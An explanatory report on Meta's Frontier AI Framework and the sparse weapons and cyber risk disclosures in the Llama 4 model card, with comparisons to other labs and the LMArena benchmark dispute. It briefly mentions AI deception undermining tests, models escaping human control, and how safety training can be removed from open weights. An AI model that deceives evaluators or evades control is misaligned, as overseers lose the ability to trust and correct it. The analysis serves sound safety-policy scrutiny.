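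Meta defines each threat scenario in advance, and distinguishes a model that provides significant uplift towards the scenario from one that meets it. Cyber 3 requires automated scams at "significantly less" than the black-market price, so a model that reduced the price by a fifth might provide uplift without meeting the scenario. The distinction works if Meta has a figure in mind, but it has not published one. It works less well for CB 3, in which a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new biological agent, because significant uplift towards a meaningful acceleration is very hard to tell apart from the acceleration itself. This confusion matters little for an open release, because Meta would withhold the weights in either case, but it matters more for whether Meta continues developing the model.

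The Center for AI Policy also noticed that the first tests check for "all" of a scenario's enabling capabilities, so a model that helps with only one important step could escape further scrutiny. The definition of high risk partly addresses this, because it includes a model that "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks". But Meta might never run the uplift study that would show a model meets that definition. For example, a model might set out laboratory procedures perfectly but be unable to interpret images. It would lack one of the example capabilities, yet its user could describe the image in words. Meta does say that comparison with the reference class can also prompt deeper testing.

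### What the framework leaves out

The framework covers only people misusing a model for cyberattacks, fraud, or chemical and biological weapons. It sets no thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, mass manipulation, AI that automates AI research, or a model that escapes human control. Meta mentions deception by a model only as something that could make tests unreliable, and automated AI research only as something that could make a model more capable after testing.

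Meta never explains which of its four criteria for including a risk the excluded risks fail. Stelling and colleagues observe that OpenAI used very similar criteria and still included AI self-improvement. Meta added loss of control in the framework's 2026 replacement.

The framework's coverage of mitigations has a gap that matters especially for open weights. Meta gives fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening, geographical restrictions and staged release as examples, but anyone who has the weights can undo or ignore most of these. Meta describes attacking its mitigations to see whether they hold, but only for models that it does not plan to release externally. It promises to account for tools that an attacker might add, but the main text does not include a commitment to test a version of the model with its refusals trained away, or an explanation of what Meta would do if it discovered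 a danger after release, when it could no longer withdraw the model.

The framework's scope is uncertain. In the introduction, Meta applies it to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, as in the Seoul commitments. In the appendix, it defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. A model that only matched the most advanced models would therefore be covered under the introduction's definition but not the appendix's. As the Center for AI Policy stressed, no American law required Meta to follow the framework in February 2025.

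### How the framework scored against others

In a December 2025 study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledged that these criteria set an aspirational standard. Meta came fourth with 21 per cent, behind Anthropic (34), OpenAI (33) and G42 (24). The median was 18 per cent, and a framework that combined the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

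Meta scored 41 per cent for modelling how risks could arise, the highest of any company, because it published threat scenarios for every outcome, the most distinctive feature of its framework. It scored zero for numerical thresholds, for plans to discover unknown kinds of risk before release, and for internal audit. Across the study's four main areas, it received 23 per cent for identifying risks, 27 for analysing them, 20 for treating them (one point below the median) and 15 for governance (five points below the median).

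The ranking depends heavily on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but they report that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. They attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since other assessments also consider safety research and model cards. A company can ignore its written commitments, as when xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which finished just above Meta's.

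## What the Llama 4 model card said in April 2025

Two months after publishing its framework, Meta released Llama 4 with about 175 words on whether the models could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The passage is under the heading "Critical Risks" in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the model card on one of the download pages. Meta lists CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials), child safety and cyberattacks there, but gives a conclusion only for cyberattacks.

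### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta says it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether access to Llama 4 would make attackers "meaningfully" more capable of planning or carrying out a chemical or biological attack, but it doesn't say what it found. In the only other sentence on the subject, Meta says it also did more red teaming and tested for violations of its content policies.

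With Llama 3, Meta had at least reported "no significant uplift" and called the risk low. Readers of the Llama 4 card can guess that the results satisfied Meta, because it released the weights. But they can't tell whether Meta found no increase in attackers' capabilities, an increase it considered too small to matter, or results too noisy to settle the question.

It is also unclear what kind of test Meta ran. "Expert-designed evaluations" could mean an uplift study like the one for Llama 3, multiple-choice questions written by virologists, or long answers that chemists marked by hand. An uplift study measures the model's help directly, but it usually has few participants. A set of questions can produce a much more precise score, but someone then has to infer from that score how much the model would help an attacker. Meta mentions no participants in its Llama 4 tests, so there may not have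 been any. Without participants, the tests could provide little evidence about how much the model would help someone carry out an attack, which takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

Meta's heading includes radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but the weapons evaluations cover only chemical and biological weapons, the two kinds for which the framework has thresholds. The content-policy tests may cover all five categories in the heading, because Meta describes them as related to "this risk area". However, they measure whether the model gives forbidden answers, not whether those answers would help anyone. A model could fail by giving a useless bomb recipe, and a refusal could count as a pass even if the model was able to give a working one.

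### Cyberattacks

Meta describes its cyber tests in more detail. It began with threat modelling, working out how an attack would proceed and what the attacker would need at each step. Someone studying ransomware, for example, might decide that amateurs struggle most with spreading it from one infected computer to the rest of a network, and then test whether a model can do that. Meta looked for abilities that would let a model automate operations or make human attackers more skilled or faster. It then collected some challenges, developed others, and tested Llama 4 and unnamed "peer models" on them.

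The tests focused on automating cyberattacks, finding and exploiting security flaws, and automating "harmful workflows". These areas roughly match the framework's three cyber outcomes. Meta asked whether Llama 4 could enable "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes", a phrase that combines two terms defined in the framework, although the card never mentions the framework by name.

Meta's threat modelling covered help for human attackers, but the model card doesn't mention measuring whether people hack better with Llama 4. Meta had measured this for Llama 3, with 62 volunteers.

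Meta concludes that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The word "introduce" is ambiguous. Meta may mean that Llama 4 lacks the abilities a catastrophic attack would require, or only that it adds no danger beyond that of models people could already use.

If Meta was judging Llama 4 against peer models, its conclusion depends heavily on which ones it chose. Comparison with another open-weight model would support the conclusion quite well, because attackers could already run that model without supervision. A closed model would provide much weaker support, because its developer still controls its use. Without scores, readers can't tell whether Llama 4 did badly outright or only relative to its peers. It might have solved 5 per cent of the challenges, or 60 per cent while the best peer model solved 65.

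The conclusion is also limited to catastrophes. Meta draws none about lesser harms, such as an increase in ordinary break-ins and fraud.

### What Meta left out

For both kinds of risk, Meta doesn't name any test, give any scores, or say how many questions, challenges or participants it used. It also doesn't provide human results for comparison, describe how it elicited the models' capabilities, name any outside evaluators, or report separate findings for Scout and Maverick.

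Meta doesn't disclose whether Llama 4 had tools, room to reason or repeated attempts. This omission matters most for the cyber conclusion, because Meta may be claiming that its models lack an ability. Meta had good reason to know that such a claim can be misleading, since less than a year earlier Glazunov and Brand had used better elicitation to get much higher scores on Meta's own buffer overflow tests.

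Scout and Maverick also differ enough to need separate results. Meta reports their benchmark scores separately in the card, with Maverick scoring 43.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and Scout 32.8 per cent. Scout is weaker on nearly every benchmark in the card, so if Meta tested only Maverick for dangerous capabilities, the results would probably cover Scout too, but testing only Scout would provide little evidence about Maverick.

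The same tables show why Meta could not simply rely on its earlier finding that Llama 3 was low-risk:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.7 | 32.8 | 43.4 |

Both new models beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on these ordinary benchmarks, Maverick by a wide margin. The benchmarks measure knowledge and skills related to the risks in question, though a higher score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

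The *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment of Llama 4 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records many of the same gaps. Nine of its yes-or-no indicators cover a model's risks and the safety measures added after the main training. Meta earned only one of the nine points, for listing the risks it had considered. The other eight indicators include disclosing test results, naming outside evaluators and reporting how well the safety measures worked. On results, the assessment quotes only the framework's general account of how Meta reviews residual risk, and notes that Meta did not disclose what those reviews found.

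Stanford CRFM gave Meta a zero for outside evaluators because Meta didn't disclose whether anyone outside the company had evaluated Llama 4 before release. Disclosing that nobody had would also have earned the point, so the zero doesn't show that no outsider tested the model. Meta's disclosures also had gaps beyond risk testing. It received a point for publishing ordinary benchmark scores, but not the one for publishing the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

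In the card, Meta acknowledges that its testing "has not covered, nor could it cover, all scenarios" and advises developers to test their own applications. Meta's licence makes users solely responsible for deciding whether using the models is appropriate. Developers can quite easily check whether a chatbot gives rude or inaccurate answers, but they can't repeat Meta's weapons and cyber tests because Meta hasn't explained what they were.

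### Filters, refusals and bare weights

Much of the card's safety text is advice for businesses that build products with Llama 4. Meta writes that it did not design the models for use "in isolation" and that developers should add protections such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, a program that detects attempts to manipulate the model. To test common uses such as chatbots, Meta attacked complete systems that combined a Llama model with Llama Guard 3 as a filter. Meta gives no results for these tests either.

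Such tests are useful to a business that will keep the filter, but they are a poor guide to the risk when someone downloads the weights. Suppose testers send a model 100 requests for dangerous help and it complies with 20. If the filter blocks 18 of those answers, the user gets two. Someone who runs the model without the filter gets 20, and someone who also trains away its refusals may get nearly 100. None of these numbers measures the quality of the answers, which requires a dangerous capability evaluation.

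In this part of the card, Meta confusingly uses "capability evaluations" to mean tests of weaknesses that come with particular features, such as long prompts, multiple languages or coding. For instance, a very long prompt might get around refusals that work in a short conversation.

Meta released Llama 4 in forms that call for different tests:

| Version | Who might use it | What Meta discloses about risk testing |
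|---|---|---|
| Chat model with a filter | Customers of a business that installs the filter | Attacked it with adversarial prompts; no results |
| Chat model alone | Anyone who downloads it | Tested it for child safety; no results |
| Chat model with its refusals trained away | A determined attacker | Nothing |
| Pretrained model, before chat and safety training | Anyone who downloads it | Nothing specific to this version |

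The chemical, biological and cyber tests don't appear in the table because Meta doesn't specify which version it used for them. The version matters more for questions about growing a pathogen, where a refusal to answer can easily look like ignorance, than for hacking challenges that a model would attempt anyway.

Meta had not given the pretrained version the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse, so an attacker who starts from it has no refusals to remove. It is less convenient than the chat model because it continues a text instead of reliably following instructions, but further training can change that. Meta put the same risk text on the pretrained Scout's page as on the chat model's.

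Meta also states that it conducted "all reported evaluations and testing" on models stored at two bytes per parameter, before any compression. This is a sensible choice for a capability test, because compression tends to make models slightly worse. But the statement is in the card's section on benchmarks, so it may not apply to the risk tests.

Meta emphasises that it worked hard to stop Llama 4 from refusing harmless requests. It says it also removed "preachy" language and included borderline and adversarial prompts in the safety training. Reducing unnecessary refusals makes a model more useful and doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous, but Meta doesn't report how often Llama 4 refuses harmful requests.

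Meta's red team included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, harmful content and different languages. The model card lists no chemists or biologists on the team, though it says Meta consulted unnamed "subject-matter experts in critical risk areas" before deciding what the team should try to make the models do.

For child safety, Meta filtered the training data, had experts test the model after fine-tuning, and used their findings to guide further training and red teaming. It also extended its tests to prompts with several images and to more languages. Child safety is the only one of the three critical risks for which Meta says at what stage of training it tested the model, but it doesn't report what the experts found.

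### What the launch post added

In its launch post, Meta describes "mitigating the most severe risks" as one of its aims but doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons. The post lists CyberSecEval, Meta's set of cyber tests, among the tools that other developers can use, but gives no cyber results for Scout or Maverick.

Meta says in the post that it filtered the data for the models' main training, but in the card it mentions filtering only in connection with child safety. Meta doesn't say in either document whether it removed material that could help someone make a weapon, such as laboratory methods for growing dangerous viruses. This omission is important because removing such material could have made the open weights less useful to an attacker.

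The post also says that Meta uses an automated red-teaming system, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, to test for known risks so that human experts can look for unfamiliar ones. Meta says it feeds data from its systematic tests back into training. This should improve the model, but it also means that Meta needs new prompts to measure the improvement fairly. Meta says that the automation helps it build a better "quantitative and qualitative picture of risk", but it does not publish any figures from this testing.

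In its figures on political bias, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Meta could also have reported how often Llama 4 refused requests for help with weapons without revealing dangerous information, although a capability score would have been more useful for an open-weight model.

### Two versions of the cyber text

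Meta does not appear to have changed the card's risk text since the release, but two versions of it are in circulation. Meta's download page included the conclusion about catastrophic cyber outcomes on 9 April 2025, four days after the release. Stanford CRFM's assessment, published in December 2025, quoted the same text from Meta's card on GitHub. The software company Red Hat publishes a copy of Meta's card that also includes the conclusion.

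Developers can also get Llama 4 through NVIDIA and Microsoft's Azure service. NVIDIA's website has a copy of Meta's card, and Azure has a lightly reworded version. Both describe how Meta tested the model for cyber risk, but neither includes what Meta concluded.

It is unclear why NVIDIA's and Microsoft's copies lack this sentence, but another small difference suggests that both companies worked from the same alternative text rather than each deleting the sentence. For the chat models' results on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, both copies label the measure "em", for exact match. Meta's download page, its GitHub card and Red Hat's copy label it "acc", for accuracy. Meta may have sent its partners a draft and added the conclusion later. Meta is less likely to have withdrawn the conclusion, because Stanford CRFM still found it in the GitHub card.

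The evidence for 2026 is weaker. ConductAtlas' *Red Teaming and Critical Risk Evaluation* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' documents, shows that the card still had all three critical-risk headings on 6 July 2026. The record doesn't quote the cyber conclusion, so it doesn't show whether the card still included it. In August 2026, Meta's product page for Llama 4 listed the models' ordinary benchmark scores and linked to Meta's protection tools, but gave no results for chemical, biological or cyber risk.

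## How the card's findings relate to the framework's thresholds

Under its framework, Meta may release a model only if it rates the model's risk as moderate. Neither Meta's model card for Llama 4 nor its launch post names the framework or gives a risk level. The card uses "Critical Risks" as a heading for a list of subjects, not as a rating, and one of those subjects, child safety, is outside the framework.

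Readers therefore have to work out what Meta's findings would mean under the framework. They can do this for cyber risk because the two documents are similar. In the card, Meta asks whether Llama 4 is "sufficiently capable to enable" catastrophic outcomes, and under the framework testers check whether a model could "potentially enable" a threat scenario. The steps leading up to that question are also much the same. Meta's cyber testers were probably using the framework, or at least thinking in its terms.

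### Matching the cyber tests to the outcomes

The closest match is with Cyber 2, the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software. One capability Meta says this requires is the ability to "reliably find and exploit security vulnerabilities" in complex, real-world code. In the card, Meta says it tested whether Llama 4 could "identify and exploit security vulnerabilities", but doesn't mention reliability or real-world code. This difference matters because Meta's buffer overflow tests from 2024 would fit the card's description, although their short programs were far easier targets than the software Cyber 2 concerns.

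Meta's tests of automated cyberattacks cover the same subject as Cyber 1. In a Cyber 1 attack, a model might have to get into a well-defended network, gain more privileges, move between computers, find the valuable data and take it out. Meta doesn't disclose whether its challenges covered whole attacks or single steps, or whether the targets had any defences. Failure against easy targets would be more informative, because a model that can't break into an unpatched server is unlikely to break into a patched one. But if Llama 4 succeeded against easy targets, Meta would have needed harder ones to reach its conclusion.

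The match with Cyber 3, large-scale automated fraud, is weak. Meta's example is "pig butchering", in which scammers spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before taking their money. The closest test in the card is whether Llama 4 could "automate harmful workflows", which could mean running such a scam but could equally mean sending out malware. The card's account of the cyber tests doesn't mention fraud or scams. Meta's later *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a smaller model for programming, gives another reason for doubt, because it ties its cyber tests only to Cyber 1 and Cyber 2.

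### What the cyber conclusion rules out

Meta concludes that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This reads most naturally as a denial of critical risk, the level for a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario. The word "plausibly" strengthens the denial, because Meta dismisses even a plausible route to catastrophe.

Strictly, the card's sentence doesn't exclude critical risk, because Meta defines its thresholds by threat scenarios but wrote the sentence about outcomes. Suppose a model can cheaply find and exploit flaws that would take experts a month to find, as in the Cyber 2 scenario, but software companies use it to fix the flaws before criminals can attack. The model would enable the scenario without causing the catastrophe. Because of this remaining barrier, Meta could lower the model's rating from critical to high. Meta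 still couldn't release the model, but the card's sentence would be true of it.

The distinction between high and moderate risk is a bigger problem, because it determines whether Meta may release a model. By definition, a high-risk model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any. Four invented models show how little the card's sentence helps here:

| Hypothetical model | Level under the framework | Is the card's cyber conclusion true of it? |
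|---|---|---|
| Hackers do no better with it than with existing tools | Moderate | Yes |
| It can carry out a whole attack, but so can a model that is already available | Moderate | Yes, if "introduce" means "add" |
| Hackers succeed three times as often with it, but have to guide it through each stage | High | Yes, if "enabling" means what it does in the framework |
| It can carry out a whole attack, and nothing else can | Critical | No |

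Meta could release only the first two.

The framework treats enabling a scenario and giving uplift towards it as different things, and Meta borrowed other terms from the framework for this part of the card. This counts against a more generous reading, in which Meta must also have meant to exclude tripling hackers' success rate. That reading is reasonable in ordinary English, where a reader might say that tripling the rate obviously introduces a plausible risk of catastrophe.

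In the framework, Meta suggests uplift studies as one way to tell the two levels apart, but in the card it mentions none for cyber risk. Perhaps the models did so badly on the first tests that Meta saw no need for one. If so, that would be a good reason to rate them moderate, and Meta could have stated it in one sentence.

Readers also can't tell how close Llama 4 came to a higher level. Meta and the other signatories agreed to monitor how close each model was to breaching a threshold, in the commitments published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments.

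In 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which instead bases its thresholds on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. A model can contribute substantially to an attack it doesn't enable by itself, so under the newer standard the card's sentence might not rule out even critical risk.

### Inferring a rating from the release

Llama 4's release also suggests how Meta rated it. If Meta releases only models that it rates moderate, it presumably rated Llama 4 moderate. This assumes that Meta applied the framework to Llama 4 and then followed it. The wording of the cyber tests supports the first assumption, and there is no particular evidence against the second.

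If both assumptions are right, Meta judged far more than it stated in the card. A moderate rating means a model gives no significant uplift towards any of the framework's eight threat scenarios. Because the framework considers how a model is released, Llama 4's rating would have to hold for weights that anyone could download and modify. Senior decision-makers would have approved the assessment of uplift, so Meta should have a record of it.

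But the inference only shows what Meta decided. Whether the decision was right depends on the tests, and the release gives no information about them. For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 new models, 100 of which would give attackers significant uplift. The developer releases each model unless the tests reveal the danger, and the tests never raise a false alarm.

- If the tests catch 90 of the 100 dangerous models, the developer releases 910 models, of which 10 are dangerous, or about 1 per cent.
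- If the tests catch only 20, the developer releases 980 models, of which 80 are dangerous, or about 8 per cent.
- With no tests at all, the developer releases all 1,000, of which 10 per cent are dangerous.

A developer's decision to release a model should greatly reduce one's concern about it if the tests were good, but should make almost no difference if they were poor. Meta didn't describe its Llama 4 tests in enough detail for readers to judge how good they were.

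This inference also cannot be used to check whether Meta kept to its framework, because it assumes that Meta did. That assumption may be reasonable in a given case, but the same reasoning would produce a moderate rating for every model Meta releases, including one it had never tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. The report also cites a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

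### Chemical and biological risk

Meta stated no finding for chemical and biological weapons, so readers can only infer one from the model's release. This is especially frustrating because Meta asked a more useful question here than it did for cyber risk, where its published answer mostly concerns the critical level. For chemical and biological risk, it tested whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase" attackers' capabilities, which is close to the framework's question about significant uplift, the difference between high and moderate risk. A clear "no" would have supported a moderate rating, as long as Meta meant an increase over existing tools. The release suggests that the answer was "no", but as with cyber risk, that shows only Meta's opinion.

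Meta also doesn't make clear which of the framework's outcomes the tests covered. It says they concerned the "proliferation" of chemical and biological weapons. In the framework, Meta uses that word for CB 1 and CB 2, which involve known weapons or their equivalents, but describes CB 3 as the "development" of weapons with new capabilities. The wording may be a coincidence, but nothing else in the card suggests that Meta tested for CB 3.

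In the card, Meta refers only to "malicious actors" and doesn't specify their skills. The framework separates people with low or moderate skills (CB 1) from highly skilled groups (CB 2 and CB 3). The distinction matters because a plain explanation of a standard laboratory method could help an amateur a great deal and be useless to a professional, while help with biological design software could be very useful to the professional and useless to the amateur. A reassuring result for one group therefore wouldn't show that the risk from the other is low.

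Five of the framework's eight threat scenarios are chemical or biological. Even if the cyber conclusion fully addressed the other three, Meta would have published findings for fewer than half of the scenarios that a moderate rating has to cover.

### Was Llama 4 advanced enough for the framework to apply?

If the framework didn't apply to Llama 4, Meta could have released the models without rating them, and we couldn't infer a rating from their release. Whether it applied depends partly on which of Meta's two definitions one uses. Under the definition in the framework's introduction, Scout and Maverick would have to "match or exceed" the most advanced models, but under the one in its appendix, they would have to "exceed" them.

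Meta made bold claims at the launch but qualified many of them. It called Llama 4 "our most advanced models yet" and Maverick the best multimodal model "in its class". It said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and was comparable to the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding. Its strongest claims were for the unreleased Behemoth, which it said outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. But Meta called Behemoth state-of-the-art only among "non-reasoning models", because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were already ahead. The blog post *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* complains that Meta chose both the benchmarks and the competitors.

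Independent results were mixed. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points and Scout 36 on an index that combines seven tests. DeepSeek V3 led with 53, and GPT-4o had 50. The firm then began accepting another format for multiple-choice answers, which raised Maverick to 50 and Scout to 43. The comparison excluded the leading reasoning models. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) ranks OpenAI's o4-mini first, closely followed by reasoning models from Google and xAI. OpenAI released o4-mini shortly after Llama 4, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available.

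Llama 4 did less well on other tests. The experimental version of Maverick came second on LMArena, but the version Meta released came 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that the differences in score were often marginal. In a test of how well models understood stories of 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 per cent, Maverick 28.1 and Scout 15.6.

On this evidence, neither model exceeded the most advanced models, so neither meets the appendix's definition. Scout doesn't meet the introduction's definition either. Maverick meets it only if the comparison leaves out reasoning models, which would be odd in a policy about the most dangerous capabilities.

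The introduction should probably take precedence over the appendix, because the introduction says the framework is "in line with" the Seoul commitments, which cover models that match the most advanced ones. A narrower definition in the appendix wouldn't fulfil those commitments. Meta has also applied the framework to a model with a weaker claim to being at the frontier. It rated Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, as moderate risk, although *CWM* (2025), which introduced the model, describes it only as "competitive" with larger and proprietary models. If Meta interpreted the framework as broadly in April 2025, it would have applied it to Maverick, and probably to Scout.

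Llama 4's middling performance is also perhaps the best argument for a moderate rating that anyone can make without seeing Meta's test results. Meta measures uplift against existing tools, so a model that trails them will usually add little. By April 2025, attackers could already download DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model that, according to Artificial Analysis, approached the best proprietary models.

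Still, a model can be mediocre overall and unusually good at something dangerous. For example, DeepSeek V3 processed only text, while Scout and Maverick could also interpret images. One of the example capabilities for CB 1 is interpreting scientific data such as images. An amateur whose cell culture was dying could have shown Maverick a photograph of it. Other open models could read images too, so the advantage may have been small. A general ranking of models can't show whether it was, so someone would have to compare how well Maverick and the alternatives handled such photographs.

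### A finding in the framework's terms

Meta could have resolved most of this uncertainty in about a hundred words. Here is an invented example, which is not a guess at what Meta found:

> We assessed Llama 4 Scout and Maverick under our Frontier AI Framework. We tested Maverick, the more capable of the two, with its refusals trained away and with web search and coding tools. Compared with existing tools, including other open-weight models, it gave no significant uplift towards any threat scenario under Cyber 1, Cyber 2, Cyber 3, CB 1 or CB 2. We did not test separately for CB 3, because the model could not reliably use biological design software. We therefore rate both models moderate risk, the level at which our framework permits release.

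This version is shorter than what Meta wrote in the card, and it would not help anyone build a weapon. It establishes that the framework applied, what Meta compared the model with, and where Meta relied on an inference instead of a direct test. It also answers the question about uplift that separates high from moderate risk. An honest version might have been less reassuring. For example, Meta would have had to disclose if it had tested the models only with their refusals intact.

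A finding of "no significant uplift" would have given outside researchers a definite claim to test, although readers would still have needed the scores to judge whether it was correct. If researchers had downloaded Maverick and found that it greatly helped amateurs with laboratory work, they could have shown that Meta's finding on CB 1 was wrong. Meta made no such finding in the card, so the same result would not have contradicted anything in the card.

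## Criticism of the card's brevity and the case in its defence

Critics of the Llama 4 card had an obvious comparison to make. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had spent roughly 1,100 words on chemical, biological and cyber risk. Less than nine months later, Meta covered the same risks in about 175 words:

| | Llama 3 paper (July 2024) | Llama 4 card (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 450 words on chemical and biological weapons and 650 on cyber risk | About 70 words on chemical and biological weapons and 105 on cyber risk |
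| Tests | An uplift study of attack planning; seven cyber tests, including an uplift study of hacking and an automated ransomware attack | "Expert-designed and other targeted evaluations"; cyber challenges that Meta does not name |
| Participants | Teams of two for attack planning, but no number of teams; 62 volunteers for hacking | None mentioned |
| Results | No figures for weapons; figures for four of the seven cyber tests | None |
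| Conclusion | "No significant uplift" and low risk for weapons; "insignificant uplift" for hackers | None for weapons; no risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" |
| Limitations | No testing is exhaustive, and hostile users may find new ways round the safeguards | Testing did not and could not cover every scenario |

Meta was about equally vague in both documents about the limits of its testing. Only Wan and colleagues, in their separate cyber paper, described the weaknesses of particular experiments.

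Meta probably didn't run an uplift study on Llama 4, judging by how the card's passage on weapons differs from the one in the Llama 3 paper. In that paper, Meta described "uplift testing" to find out whether the model could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of actors to plan such attacks". The card has a very similar sentence, but in place of "uplift testing" Meta wrote "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations". Meta would have had little reason to choose a vaguer term if it had run another uplift study.

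Meta doesn't appear to have published a research paper on Llama 4. If it had, this comparison would be unfair, because a model card is normally shorter than a paper. The European Open Source AI Index, a research project that rates how open AI models are, had found neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper for the model by September 2025. In December, Stanford CRFM drew its evidence about Llama 4's risks from the card, the launch post, the framework and the documentation for Llama Guard.

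A footnote on the first page of *The Llama 4 Herd* (January 2026) describes the paper as an independent synthesis and "not an official Meta publication". It is easy to mistake for the missing report because it has almost the same title as the Llama 3 paper and ends with a very long list of Meta's contributors. Its short section on safety relies on what Meta had already made public.

### What critics and raters recorded

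Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, wrote in 2025 that Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber threats but "didn't even share the results". He later added that Meta hadn't said what the results indicated about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities. Both criticisms are accurate, although Meta did give a conclusion for cyber risk.

He made the first of them in passing, in an article mostly about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those companies had published their scores, but he thought they had mostly failed to explain why the scores meant their models were safe. By his standard, Meta would have needed to add a table of scores to the card, explain how it interpreted them, and say what results would have changed its mind.

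In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, compared what seven companies had published about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It recorded "minimal details" and "no quantitative results" for Meta in two areas, chemical and biological risk and cyber risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published quantitative results in both areas. Unlike Meta, all three had also classified their models' biological or chemical risk under their own safety frameworks.

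The institute counted pages too:

| Models | Length of card | Pages on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 36 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 |

Google's card was only two and a half pages longer than Meta's, so a short card can still contain a fair amount about dangerous capabilities. Part of the gap exists because the other companies also tested whether their models could automate AI research or deceive their developers, and the institute found no such tests from Meta. But Google's results on weapons and cyber risk alone took up about four pages.

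The comparison is harsh on Meta in one respect, because Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help people develop weapons and so had more to explain. The institute also found no dangerous capability evaluations from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta therefore disclosed more than these three companies but less than the three leading developers.

A developer needs to write little to score better than Meta did in Stanford CRFM's index, where Meta earned one of nine points for risks and safety measures. To get the point for test results, Meta had to publish precise figures for most of the risks it listed. In Stanford CRFM's sample answer, an imaginary developer names one public test and gives five numbers, including a 12 per cent success rate for attempts to get help with designing a bioweapon.

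Meta could have written something similar in about 50 words, but it wouldn't have been very informative. A success rate of this kind mostly measures refusals, which matter little in an open model. Another sign that the index fits open models poorly is that Meta lost a point for not disclosing how it protects its weights from theft, even though it was giving them away.

In the same index, Stanford CRFM gave Meta a point for publishing risk thresholds, based on the framework, but no credit for reporting how Llama 4 measured up to them.

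The Future of Life Institute graded companies again in December 2025. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta came sixth of eight, with a grade in the D range. This is weak evidence about the card, because the grade also covers matters such as current harms and plans for controlling superintelligence. Meta's response to the institute's survey is more relevant. The survey was an easy opportunity to add to what it had published, and Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't answer.

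### The experimental Maverick

The loudest dispute about Llama 4 was over its ranking on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by popular vote, and not over weapons. Meta had entered a version of Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and had not released, and this version came second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the result had impressed him and that he was kicking himself "for not reading the small print", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

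In a response that Willison (2025) also reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the old policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the downloadable Maverick to the site and changed its policies. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version then ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

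Meta had some defence, since LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the name of its entry, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many kinds of custom version. Researchers from Cohere, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere soon criticised the leaderboard itself, according to 404 Media, and LMArena replied that some of their numbers were wrong. Still, voters couldn't tell from the entry's name that the model they were rating wasn't available to download.

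Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes an anonymous post that made a more serious accusation. Its writer claimed to have resigned from Meta because managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into Llama 4's later training, which can raise a model's score without giving it the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The writer also asked Meta to leave their name off "Llama 4's Technical Report", so if the post was genuine, Meta was planning to publish one.

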